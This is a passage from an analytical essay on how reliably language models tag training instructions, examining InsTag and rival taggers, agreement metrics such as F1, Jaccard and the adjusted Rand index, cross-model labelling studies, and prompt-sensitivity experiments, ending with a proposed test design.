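| Agreement of GPT-4.1 with humans (κ) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

InsTagger's coverage of 0.45 means it missed more than half of the reference tags. This is some direct evidence of omissions, though for the distilled tagger rather than ChatGPT. The figure also depends on the reference tags, and Niu and colleagues don't explain who wrote them. A longer or more detailed reference list would lower any tagger's coverage.

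The kappas are reasonably high, but they show only that people and GPT-4.1 mostly gave the same verdicts. To judge coverage, they had to decide, for example, whether *GCD* covers *greatest common divisor*. They could agree on every such match even if the reference list were poor.

Niu and colleagues conclude from the comparison without the critic that the review step is necessary. The review step clearly made the tags more specific, raising fineness by about 15 percentage points, but coverage and precision rose by only 2 and 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 samples. The improvement in fineness isn't very surprising, because the critic, o4-mini, was told to reject vague categories such as *Math*, and GPT-4.1 then judged the tags by a similar standard.

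### Why precision fell from 96% to 25%

The gap is larger than it looks, because InsTag's 96.1% is the share of instructions whose tags were all judged correct, while TaggerEval's 0.25 is the share of individual tags. By the rough estimate above, judges accepted about 99% of individual tags in InsTag and 25% in TaggerEval. InsTagger's tags are unlikely to have been that much worse in any ordinary sense.

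The most important difference is probably the standard for a correct tag. Niu and colleagues describe precision as whether a tag correctly reflects the instruction, but the prompt they print for this test doesn't include the instruction. GPT-4.1 is given only the generated tags and the reference tags, and it must reject any generated tag that matches no reference tag or is too broad. In the prompt's example, the reference list contains *DFS* (depth-first search, a method for exploring a graph), and the generated tag *Graph Algorithm* gets a zero. Depth-first search is a graph algorithm, so a judge using InsTag's prompt would most likely accept the tag.

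InsTagger could hardly score well under this rule because it was trained on ChatGPT's coarse-grained tags. GPT-4.1 rated 87% of InsTagger's tags too broad in the fineness test, and the precision test penalized broad tags again. The published scores don't show how many of InsTagger's precision failures were wrong tags and how many were correct but general.

A reference list can make a test too strict or too lenient. The prompt that Niu and colleagues used to generate training tags includes an example problem, finding the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, with a worked solution that breaks both numbers into prime factors. The example output has three tags: *Greatest Common Divisor*, *Prime Factorization* and *Euclidean Algorithm*. If these were the reference tags in TaggerEval, *Mathematics*, a likely tag from InsTagger, would count as wrong. *Prime Factorization* would count as right,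 but a tagger that saw only the question would have to guess that the solution used this method. *Euclidean Algorithm* would also count as right, although it is a different method that appears in neither the question nor the solution, and a judge who read the problem might well reject it.

Some of the gap must also come from distillation, since InsTagger's tags didn't always match ChatGPT's. InsTagger may do worse on instructions unlike its training data. It is also built on a 2023 model, while the TAGS tagger uses a 2025 model of similar size. Still, InsTagger's F1 of 73.4% with approximate matching suggests most of its tags were close to ChatGPT's, so distillation alone probably can't explain a fall to 25%.

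The samples also differed. Lu and colleagues drew theirs from public datasets that included many everyday requests. Niu and colleagues say only that their 100 samples are of high quality and span diverse domains. More than half of the data they used to train their own tagger was mathematics, code and science. If TaggerEval has a similar mix, it favours their tagger over a general-purpose intention tagger.

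Finally, neither Niu and colleagues' result nor Lu and colleagues' is independent. Niu and colleagues graded a rival system on samples and criteria they chose themselves, and they had trained their own tagger to produce the specific tags that score well on those criteria. The criteria are sensible for choosing training data by specific concepts. Lu and colleagues graded their own system by a standard that suited it.

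The 96.1% is more relevant to whether InsTag's tags are correct, though it describes ChatGPT in 2023. InsTagger's low fineness score is a warning to anyone who wants to separate matrix decomposition from linear equations, and its 25% precision adds little to that warning. Niu and colleagues could have made the comparison clearer by also running both taggers through InsTag's precision test, in which the judge reads the instruction, but they report no such result.

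### InsTag's tests with other models

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, used InsTag's tagging and judging prompts to study diversity in training data. They tagged 117,000 instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT and two other datasets with Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, an open model, and ran what they call a consistency check with Qwen2.5-72B. Using a judge from a different developer was a good choice because it makes shared misreadings less likely than when GPT-4 judges ChatGPT.

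They print InsTag's precision and consistency prompts almost unchanged, but they don't report the judge's pass rate for either test or explain what happened to tags that failed. The 2026 conference version by Li and colleagues has no pass rates either, so we can't use their study to check InsTag's rates of 96.1% and 86.6%.

Li and colleagues did check the model that judged their chatbots' responses, Nemotron, against GPT-4 Turbo. On 500 pairs of responses, the two models reached opposite verdicts only 8% of the time. The same comparison for the tag judge would have shown whether a newer model applies InsTag's criteria as GPT-4 did.

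### Two correct answers

A judge can establish that a tag plausibly describes an instruction, but an instruction has many plausible descriptions, and a tagger run twice may choose different ones. Suppose the first run gives the breakfast request the published tags, *food recommendation*, *quantity* and *health*, and the second gives it *nutrition advice* and *list writing*. All five tags are reasonable, so a judge should accept both sets. Yet the sets have no tag in common, and the tag count has dropped from three to two.

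Merging might fix some of this, for example by combining *nutrition advice* with *food recommendation*, but it can't restore the missing third tag. Across a dataset, the average tag count and the coverage of the vocabulary could both change between runs while precision stayed at 100%. Researchers can measure these changes only by tagging the same instructions again and comparing the tags.

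## Do different models assign the same tags?

No published study seems to have compared the free-form tags that independent models write for the same instructions. The closest evidence suggests that models would usually agree on an instruction's broad subject but much less often on the exact tags. InsTagger, which Lu and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT, produced ChatGPT's exact tag only about a third of the time. In two studies from 2026, unrelated models agreed much more closely, but they were labeling long texts and images, and neither task is much like tagging instructions.

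### Scoring two lists of tags

Suppose a user wants a polite email asking a landlord to fix the heating. Model A tags this instruction *email writing*, *politeness*, *repair request* and *housing*. Model B tags it *email drafting*, *politeness* and *maintenance request*. Most people would probably say the two sets of tags mean the same thing, except that B's leaves out *housing*.

With exact matching, the lists share only *politeness*. If A's list is the reference, B's precision is one third, its recall is one quarter and its F1 is 0.29. Making B's list the reference would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged, so F1 can measure agreement even when neither list is treated as correct.

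Another common score is the Jaccard index, the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) here is one out of six, or 0.17. For a single pair of lists, J = F1 / (2 − F1), so the Jaccard index is lower than F1 whenever the lists partly agree. A Jaccard index from one study therefore isn't directly comparable with an F1 from another.

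Fuzzy matching changes the result much more. Suppose the two email tags have a cosine similarity of 0.93 and the two request tags 0.86. All three of B's tags then match at a threshold of 0.8, but only two match at 0.9.

| Score for the same two lists | Result |
|---|---|
| Jaccard, exact match | 0.17 |
| F1, exact match | 0.29 |
| F1, cosine above 0.9 | 0.57 |
| F1, cosine above 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Mean cosine between B's tags and A's closest tags | 0.93 |

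The mean cosine is the most flattering score, partly because it ignores *housing*, which has no counterpart in B's list.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) ignores wording altogether and compares how two models group a set of items, so it can't score a single instruction. It counts the pairs of items that both models put together and corrects for chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

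The maximum is the average of the two models' pair counts. Suppose A labels three instructions *email writing* and three others *recipes*, while B labels these groups *correspondence* and *cooking*. The models have no label in common, but the ARI is 1 because the groups are identical. Now suppose B moves one recipe request to *correspondence* because the user wants to send the recipe to a friend. Of the 15 possible pairs, A puts 6 together, B puts 7 together, and both put the same 4 together. By chance, they would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average, so the ARI falls to (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

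The adjusted Rand index suits an open vocabulary because synonyms don't affect it. But it requires each item to belong to exactly one group, and an instruction with four tags belongs to four groups, so researchers would have to pick a main tag for each instruction or compare the models one tag at a time.

### How closely InsTagger matched ChatGPT

The closest evidence about intention tags themselves comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared InsTagger's tags with ChatGPT's normalized tags. InsTagger's F1 was 31.8% with exact matching and 73.4% with fuzzy matching, which accepted a tag if its cosine similarity with any of ChatGPT's tags was above 0.8.

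If InsTagger assigned about as many tags as ChatGPT, roughly 32 of every 100 of InsTagger's tags were identical to one of ChatGPT's. Just over 40 more matched only under the fuzzy test, and about 27 didn't match under either test. Differences in wording can therefore explain at most about 60% of the exact-match failures.

The true share is probably lower, because normalization had already merged the most obvious synonyms before InsTagger was trained. InsTag probably merged tags at a similarity of 0.95, in which case any two tags left in its vocabulary were less similar than that. Many of the near matches were therefore probably pairs of separate tags in InsTag's vocabulary.

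Some near matches may also be disagreements. A plot of InsTag's most frequent tags shows many with the same second word, such as *request*, *inquiry*, *analysis* or *manipulation*. *String manipulation* and *data manipulation* could easily have a similarity above 0.8, although reversing the letters of a word and reshaping a spreadsheet are different tasks. So could *code generation* and *code modification*, which differ in whether the user already has some code.

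Another weakness of the rule is that several of InsTagger's tags can match the same ChatGPT tag. For the landlord request, *email writing*, *email drafting* and *email composition* could all count as correct by matching one reference tag. Lu and colleagues don't report how InsTagger's tags score against ChatGPT's tags for a different, randomly chosen instruction, so it is unclear how far the 73.4% is above chance.

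Finding every instruction tagged *error handling* in a dataset requires exact matches, and 31.8% is a poor result for that purpose. The fuzzy score is a reasonable measure when the goal is only a rough idea of what each instruction is about. Disagreement between models may affect tag coverage less than either score suggests, since a tag has to appear only once in a dataset to count.

InsTagger's agreement with ChatGPT is also an imperfect measure of how often independent models would agree. InsTagger was trained on hundreds of thousands of queries that ChatGPT had tagged, and its test questions came from the same datasets, so an unrelated model would probably match ChatGPT's wording less often. But InsTagger was small even by 2023 standards and may have misread instructions that a stronger model would understand. Some of ChatGPT's tags may also have been unpredictable for any imitator, if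 ChatGPT would have chosen different ones on a second run.

### Three models label the same texts

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) compares unrelated models more cleanly. Kwon and Zou gave 16 open models nearly empty prompts, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 texts to see which subjects each model tended to write about. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then labelled each text in its own words with a broad category, such as *mathematics*, and a subcategory, such as *topology*.

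GPT-OSS-120B had written some of the texts it labeled, so Kwon and Zou worried that its labels might be biased. They had Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 of the texts and counted how often the labels matched.

| Labellers | Same label |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.72% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.54% |
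| All three | 63.29% |

These figures imply that at least two of the three models agreed on about 92% of the texts. Chance explains little of the agreement between models. Even among the texts that GPT-OSS models wrote, where programming made up 27.1% and mathematics 24.6%, two labellers picking tags at random in those proportions would agree only about 15% of the time. With that much chance agreement, kappa for the three pairs of models would be between 0.67 and 0.71.

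Kwon and Zou had first merged variants such as *sport* and *sports* by hand. Without this merging, agreement was only about 3% lower, so wording was a minor problem. Most of the remaining disagreements were about a text's subject, often whether it was medicine or biology, or computer science or mathematics. A Python program for a mathematical problem, for example, could reasonably get either of the last two tags. A tagger that can write several tags could include both subjects, which would remove some of these disagreements.

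In other ways the task was easier than intention tagging. The labelling prompt called for a broad discipline and listed twelve examples, including mathematics and cooking. In the full dataset, 123 categories covered 98.6% of the texts, whereas InsTag's vocabulary has thousands of tags. The texts could also be up to 4,096 tokens long, usually enough to make the subject clear. A one-line instruction gives the tagger much less information, and the tagger has to identify what the user wants as well as the subject.

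The subcategories would be a better comparison with intention tags, but the agreement table appears to cover only the broad categories. Wording probably affects agreement more at the finer level. For example, *algorithm design* and *algorithmic problem solving* were both common subcategories in GPT-OSS-120B's labels, but the boundary between them is unclear, so two models could divide the same programming texts between them quite differently.

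Category totals varied less between models than individual labels did. The five most common categories were largely the same for all three models, and each model put more than half of the GPT-OSS texts in mathematics or programming. This is encouraging for comparisons of datasets, where individual errors can cancel out. But they won't cancel out if one model consistently uses *biology* where another uses *medicine*, because every medical dataset would then shift in the same direction.

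Kwon and Zou found a hint of this kind of problem when they had models rate the difficulty of the mathematics and programming texts on a four-level scale. Claude and Gemini both rated GPT-OSS's texts as the most advanced, but the gap between GPT-OSS and the other model families was smaller in Gemini's ratings. If tag counts behave the same way, two taggers could agree on which dataset is more complex but disagree about how much more complex it is.

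### Labels for clusters of images

De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) report even higher agreement in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, on a task that gave the models less room to differ. They generated 28,000 images from prompts such as "a successful person" and had a vision model describe each one. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 121 clusters, and Qwen2.5-72B gave each cluster a detailed label and a broader one. One cluster had the detailed label "adult man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office" and the broader label *office work*.

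They then kept the clusters fixed and repeated the labelling with two other models.

| Compared with Qwen2.5-72B | Detailed labels, mean cosine | Broad labels, ARI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The cosines are hard to interpret because De Rosa Palmini and colleagues don't report a baseline for the labels of unrelated clusters. Even those might be fairly similar, since nearly all the labels describe a person in a setting. Labels that differ only in "man" and "woman" would probably score very high, although gender is one of the main things the study measures.

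The prompt also gave the models most of the words for their labels. For each cluster, it listed the most frequent descriptors with their counts, such as "suit (1233)" and "desk (730)", and asked for a short phrase. Three competent models working from the same ranked list should produce similar phrases. The prompt even included the office label as an example of a good answer. This affects only one of the 121 clusters, but that cluster was the most common scene for several of the values, including success.

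The ARI is better evidence because it is corrected for chance and doesn't depend on wording. It shows the models mostly agreed about which clusters belonged to the same situation. But Qwen2.5-72B's labels divided the 121 clusters into 56 situations, so many situations must have contained only one or two clusters, and the score depends on relatively few pairs of clusters.

In another check, closer to swapping the tagger in a pipeline like InsTag, they replaced the vision model that described the individual images and reran the clustering and labelling. For each combination of image generator and value, they calculated the effective number of different scenes, a measure of diversity that gives little weight to rare scenes. The rank correlation with the original results was 0.95 for one replacement model and 0.90 for the other. For the broader situations, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.87.

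So two models can describe the same items in different words and still rank collections by diversity in nearly the same order. The absolute scores changed slightly, which De Rosa Palmini and colleagues attribute to differences in how wordy and varied the descriptions were. InsTag's measures may not be as consistent across models, because tag coverage counts rare tags as much as common ones, and taggers seem most likely to differ on rare tags.

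### How rarely people choose the same word

These scores look impressive compared with how often people choose the same term. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* found that the chance of two people favouring the same term for an object was below 0.20 in all five areas studied. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) gives a range of 0.07 to 0.18 for computer commands. For example, people might try *remove*, *delete*, *erase*, *kill* or *trash* to get rid of a file.

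Accepting synonyms makes agreement more likely, but people may use the same word for different things. According to Brennan's account of the 1987 experiments, the chance of agreement was still only about 80% with as many as 20 synonyms for a command. In an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. Fuzzy matching of tags has a similar trade-off, since a looser rule finds more true synonyms but also accepts more pairs with different meanings.

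The 75% for models and the 18% for people come from different tasks, so they don't show that models are four times as consistent as people. The people named things without any examples, while Kwon and Zou's labellers chose a discipline with a list of suggestions in the prompt. People would surely agree more often under those conditions. Kwon and Zou labelled about 100 texts by hand and found human labelling too unreliable across such a wide range of subjects, but they don't report an agreement score. InsTagger's 31.8% isn't directly comparable with the human figures either, because each of its tags could match any one of several reference tags.

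People also agree more once they have something to copy. Brennan describes experiments in which a computer answered users with a different word from theirs, such as *school* when they had typed *college*. When the computer asked whether they meant *school*, they adopted its word 94% of the time in text and 88% in speech. When it used the word without comment, they adopted it 37% of the time in text and 58% in speech. Sample tags in a prompt might affect models similarly, so some of the agreement in the 2026 studies may come from the examples.

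Models may also agree because they have similar default responses. Kwon and Zou asked each of 14 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. In the usual chat format, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without the chat formatting, answers varied much more. Taggers normally run in the chat format, so two models that both write *information request* may be giving the same default response. Their agreement is good evidence that another model would write the same tag, but weaker evidence that the tag is the best description of the instruction.

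### The missing comparison

A proper test on instructions could use existing data. Li and colleagues used InsTag's prompt with a Llama-based model to tag Alpaca and ShareGPT, which ChatGPT had already tagged for InsTag, so anyone with both sets of tags could compare them. Niu and colleagues ran InsTagger and their own tagger on the same 100 samples, but they scored each against reference tags and report no comparison between the two.

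Such a test would have to account for differences in the number of tags. The 2026 studies avoided this problem because their labellers gave each item one label at each level of detail, while an intention tagger can write any number of tags. In the landlord example, A wrote four tags and B wrote three. If that difference held across a dataset, the measured complexity would be 25% lower with B than with A, even if fuzzy matching accepted every tag that B wrote.

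A constant difference of this kind would matter little because B would still rank the datasets in the same order as A. The ranking could change if B wrote fewer tags only for some kinds of instruction, for example by tagging a long programming request as one task where A tagged each requirement. A useful study would therefore report each model's tag count and coverage for every dataset, and the overlap between the models' tags. It would also need to run each model twice, because tags from two different models can't be expected to match more closely than tags from two runs of the same model.

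## How much do the tags depend on the prompt?

Running the same tagger twice on the same instructions would show how much its tags vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the prompt, which is probably the larger effect. In experiments from 2026 on simpler labelling tasks, most models repeated their labels reliably but changed many of them when researchers presented the same task differently.

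Lu and colleagues don't report running InsTag's tagger a second time or trying a different tagging prompt. They did have GPT-4 score their finished chatbots three times, because they noticed its scores varied. They also found that ChatGPT followed their formatting instructions inconsistently, which is one reason they merged tags afterwards.

### Stability and prompt sensitivity

A tagger can easily be both stable and prompt-sensitive. It is stable if it writes the same tags when rerun on the same instructions with nothing changed, and prompt-sensitive if the tags change when a researcher replaces the prompt with another reasonable one.

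For the request for a polite email asking a landlord to fix the heating, a prompt that asks for the user's main intentions might produce the tags *email writing* and *repair request* on every run. A prompt that asks for everything the user wants might add *politeness* and *housing*, also on every run. Both sets of tags are correct and repeatable, but the second is twice as large.

The temperature setting affects only stability. It controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Repeated runs at temperature 0 will give nearly identical tags, but a different prompt might still produce different ones.

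### The wording of InsTag's prompt

InsTag's prompt is only a few sentences long, but it contains several choices that another researcher could reasonably have made differently.

| InsTag's prompt | Reasonable alternative | What would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| "Coarse-grained" tags | Fine-grained tags | Vocabulary size, tag coverage, tag recall |
| "Main intentions" | All intentions | Tag count |
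| No set number of tags | One to three tags | Tag count |
| *Spelling and Grammar Check* and *Cosplay* as examples | Other examples, or none | Wording of tags, agreement with other taggers |
| An explanation for each tag | Tags only | Possibly tag count |
| Tags that "distinguish instructions" | Tags that describe instructions | Vocabulary size |

The tag count is the measure most sensitive to the prompt. Lu and colleagues' datasets averaged between roughly two and six tags per instruction. A prompt that produced one more tag for every instruction would raise each dataset's measured complexity by about a quarter of that range, without any change in the data.

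A prompt for all intentions could also change how datasets rank, because it would probably add more tags to some instructions than to others. The breakfast request has little left to tag, while the blog request still has its database library and status codes. Suppose a chat dataset averages 3.0 tags and a programming dataset 2.8 with a prompt for main intentions. With a prompt for all intentions, the averages might rise to 3.4 and 4.6, and the programming dataset would rank as more complex.

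The level of detail affects tag coverage in a similar way. Suppose coarse tagging produces a vocabulary of 100 tags, of which a chat dataset uses 60 and a mathematics dataset uses 5. Finer tagging splits mathematics into 300 tags and everything else into 700. The chat dataset now uses 350 of the 1,000 tags, so its coverage falls from 60% to 35%. The mathematics dataset uses 250, so its coverage rises from 5% to 25%. The gap narrows because variety within mathematics now counts towards coverage. Coarse tags would also tend to raise tag recall between datasets, since two datasets are more likely to share *mathematics* than *Pell equation*.

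ChatGPT seems to have followed the request for coarse tags only loosely, since it wrote tags as specific as *for loop*. It also gave the breakfast request the tag *quantity*, which few people would call a main intention. A newer model that follows instructions more literally might write fewer and broader tags from the same prompt. So reusing InsTag's prompt with a different model, as Li and colleagues did, may not produce equally detailed tags.

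The two examples could also influence the tags. *Spelling and Grammar Check* puts two tasks into one tag, so a model that imitates it might combine other pairs of tasks and lower the tag count. Lu and colleagues presumably used *Cosplay* to mean role-play, a common request to chatbots. If one tagger copied *Cosplay* and another wrote *role-play*, their tags would differ, and the merging steps might not combine them.

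A plot of the tags that occur more than 2,000 times shows a faint sign of copying. The plot includes only the first two words of each tag, and one tag appears to begin *spelling and*. ChatGPT may have copied it from the examples in the prompt, but many users do want their spelling checked. Tagging the same instructions without the examples would show whether the tag depends on them.

Lu and colleagues wrote a second prompt, for InsTagger. It requests "tags of user intentions" with explanations, but it has no examples and doesn't limit the tags to coarse ones or main intentions. These differences mattered little for InsTagger, which learned its tagging style from ChatGPT's existing tags. With a model not trained on such tags, the two prompts could produce quite different tags, though both are reasonable ways to request them.

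### Tagging abilities instead of intentions

For Infinity Instruct Subject, Du and colleagues asked for ability tags instead of intention tags. This is more than a rewording, and it could reverse which of two instructions gets more tags. The breakfast request has three intention tags but might get only one ability tag. A request to prove a hard theorem might get two intention tags but three ability tags: *number theory*, *algebra* and *logical reasoning*. Either count could pass as a measure of complexity, but the intention count mostly reflects how much the user specifies, and the ability count how much the assistant has to know.

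Du and colleagues then used the number of tags to choose training data. They treated any instruction with more than four fine-grained tags as complex and requiring several skills, and included it among the seeds for generating new instructions. A prompt that produced one more tag per instruction would have moved every instruction with exactly four tags over the threshold. This could affect many instructions. InsTag's pooled data averaged 4.48 tags per sample, so if Du and colleagues' tagger assigned about as many, their threshold was close to the middle of the distribution.

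Their rule for rare instructions has a similar weakness. They kept every instruction with at least one tag that occurred fewer than 200 times. A prompt that encouraged specific tags would produce more rare tags, so more instructions would count as rare.

### Twelve designs for labelling tweets

The best evidence for separating stability from sensitivity comes from Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. They had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, but the researchers varied three features of the task:

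- whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech in separate calls or together, and in which order
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

These choices combine into 12 designs. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, at temperature 1.

The three runs agreed closely, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, whose kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.80. Agreement between different designs with the same model was lower, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Reiter and colleagues compared designs using each tweet's most common label from the three runs, which removes some of the chance variation, so single runs would probably agree slightly less.

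They also estimated how much each source of variation affected the share of tweets the models labelled offensive or hateful. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

Changing the design shifted the results about 15 times as much as repeating the run did. Across all combinations of model and design, the estimated share of the same tweets that contained hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Repeating a single combination would have revealed almost none of this variation.

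Some seemingly minor prompt changes affected the labels. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and requesting a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Like a confidence score, InsTag's explanations are an extra output alongside the label, so requesting them could change which tags the model writes, or how many.

The effects also differed between models. Showing tweets in groups raised the share of tweets labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. So the effect of a prompt change measured on one tagger couldn't be used to correct the tags of another. Human pretests wouldn't help much either, because judging the two categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled as offensive by about 6 percentage points but raised the share that the models did by 2.7 points.

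Reiter and colleagues chose categories with disputed boundaries, and acknowledge that tasks with clearer answers may be less sensitive to the prompt. Intention tagging probably falls in between, because it is usually obvious whether an instruction mentions Python, but deciding whether *quantity* is an intention takes judgement.

### Twenty wordings of one question

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested the effect of prompt wording directly. The main task used 500 questions from TREC, a collection of questions labelled by the type of answer each one calls for: number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. This is closer to intention tagging than the tweets are, since the labels concern what the asker wants. Liu wrote 20 prompts that were supposed to mean the same thing, ten formal and ten conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B labelled the questions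 with each prompt at temperature 0.

GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, depending on the prompt. The best prompt was an instruction to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer expected. The worst was a description of someone asking the question, with a question about what kind of answer they expected. Despite this apparently minor difference in wording, the best prompt produced 131 more correct labels out of 500 than the worst. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

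Some of the prompts may not have been fully equivalent. They listed the six labels without defining them, so each prompt's wording had to convey what the labels meant. For example, a question that asks what an abbreviation stands for is about an abbreviation, but the person expects a description as the answer. A prompt that stresses the expected answer could reasonably produce a different label than one that stresses the question's meaning. The same could happen with intention tags, because "intentions", "purposes" and "requests" are near synonyms that a tagger might interpret differently.

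In the second task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Liu concludes that prompts matter less when a model can rely on factual knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. Ratings looked very consistent when Liu gave partial credit for near misses, such as "true" and "mostly true". When only identical labels counted, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of statements. By comparison, GPT-4o mini averaged about 71% on the TREC questions. Liu points out that agreement varied less between pairs of prompts on PolitiFact, but this means only that most pairs had similar levels of agreement, and those levels weren't high.

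Liu also tested majority voting as a remedy, using the most common label that several prompts gave each question. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 71% between single prompts to nearly 90% between groups of five and 95% between groups of ten. The 95% figure may be inflated. If Liu drew the groups from the same 20 prompts, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average, which would raise their agreement.

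Voting reduces the influence of any one wording, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce. It also multiplies the cost by the number of prompts. Ten prompts may be affordable for 500 questions but would be expensive for a dataset of several million instructions.

### Prompts and ambiguous texts

Some prompt sensitivity may come from the texts themselves. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Each task asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and compared their labels with those of language models.

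One study tested the effect of the prompt by dividing it into six components, including a definition, classification rules and a cue to reason step by step. Switching each component on or off produced 64 prompts, which the researchers ran through seven open models. They also ran each model ten times at temperature 1.

The table shows results for four of the models. The "repeats" column shows the share of texts whose label changed at least once in the ten runs. The "prompts" column shows the approximate probability that two randomly chosen prompts gave a text different labels, in the seven studies where the human coders agreed most.

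| Model | Repeats, humans agreed | Repeats, humans disagreed | Prompts, humans agreed | Prompts, humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.3% |

Gemma's labels were stable across repeated runs but still sensitive to the prompt. Repeating a prompt ten times changed its label on only about 2% of the texts that the human coders disagreed on, but any two prompts gave different labels for about 16% of these texts. Using repeated runs to look for doubtful labels would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

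For most of the models, changing the prompt had more effect on texts that people disagreed about than on other texts. The exception was Mistral, the oldest model, which was about equally sensitive on both kinds of text. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules rather than model error. This seems right for the stronger models, although the 64 prompts were not paraphrases of each other. Some left out the definition or the classification rules, information that would matter especially for borderline texts.

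Clearer instructions can help both people and models. When researchers in one study added more explicit criteria for borderline cases, agreement among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most recent models also agreed more with the humans, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

InsTag's prompt has hardly any rules for what counts as an intention. It doesn't specify whether to count a required format, a polite tone or the number of entries in a list, and two careful people could easily disagree. Deciding these cases in the prompt would probably make the tag count more consistent, at least with a capable tagger.

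### From fixed labels to free tags

None of these experiments used free-form tags or the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so we can't use their figures to estimate how sensitive InsTag was to its prompt. Their main lesson still applies, because a model that writes free-form tags also has to interpret its prompt. Running the same prompt again can't show how the model would have responded to a different one.

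Raw tags are probably more sensitive to the prompt than fixed labels. With a fixed list, changing the prompt can only change which label an item gets. When the model writes its own tags, changing the prompt can also change their wording or level of detail. Merging tags would undo only some of these changes.

Each item in these experiments got a fixed number of labels, so they have no equivalent to the number of tags. The closest parallel is the share of tweets that a model labelled as offensive, which changed by several percentage points when the design made the model more or less willing to apply the label. A prompt that makes a tagger more willing to add marginal tags would similarly raise the number of tags on every instruction that has such tags. These errors would all be in the same direction, so tagging more instructions wouldn't average them out.

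Majority voting is also harder with free tags. If three prompts produce *email writing*, *email drafting* and *correspondence*, no tag has a majority until someone merges them. Even after merging, the tag count depends on the voting rule. Suppose all five prompts find an instruction's main intention, and two of the five find each of four minor intentions. A single prompt finds 2.6 tags on average. Keeping only the tags that most prompts produced leaves one, while keeping every tag gives five. Majority voting could therefore make the tags more repeatable but make demanding instructions look simpler than they are.

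Comparisons between datasets may still be valid even if the tags depend on the prompt. Reiter and colleagues point out that comparing groups is safer than estimating absolute levels, if the same model and design are used throughout and affect every group equally. It is doubtful that a prompt affects the tags for every group equally, since changing it from "main" to "all" intentions would probably affect programming instructions more than everyday questions.

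### A test for instruction tags

A direct test could start with 200 instructions from each of ten datasets that InsTag covered, chosen to include real conversations, generated exercises, mathematics and code. Using only the first instruction of each conversation would avoid follow-ups that make no sense alone. Twelve prompts would be enough to separate the main effects:

- InsTag's original prompt
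- five paraphrases by five different people, since one person's paraphrases may share the same habits (a limitation that Liu acknowledges)
- six versions with one change each: "fine-grained" for "coarse-grained", "all" for "main", no examples, two different examples, no explanations, and the request placed before the instruction instead of after it

Each prompt should run five times at temperature 1, and the original prompt another five times at temperature 0, which makes 130,000 calls per model. Using two models from different developers would take 260,000 calls, about a third of the size of InsTagger's training data.

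The researchers would then merge the raw tags from all runs into one vocabulary, so that synonyms from different prompts have the same chance of matching. They should skip the frequency filter, because repeated runs would inflate the counts of rare tags. For each instruction, they could compute F1 between every pair of tag lists and compare two averages:

prompt effect = mean F1 with the same prompt − mean F1 with different prompts

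If F1 averaged 0.80 between repeated runs of the same prompt and 0.55 between different prompts, chance would account for the drop from 1 to 0.80, and the prompt for the further drop to 0.55. Reporting the paraphrases separately from the six deliberate changes would show whether wording alone affects the tags, or whether they change only when the prompt requests something different. The average F1 between tags for unrelated instructions would provide a baseline.

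The last step is to rank the ten datasets by tag count and by coverage under each prompt, then compute the rank correlation between prompts. WizardLM used ChatGPT to rewrite Alpaca's instructions into more complicated ones, so a prompt that ranked Alpaca as more complex than WizardLM would be suspect. For the other pairs, a difference is meaningful only if it exceeds the spread across paraphrases of the prompt. If rewording the prompt typically moves the gap between two datasets by half a tag, a gap of 0.3 tags doesn't show that one is more complex.

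## What the merging and filtering of tags changes

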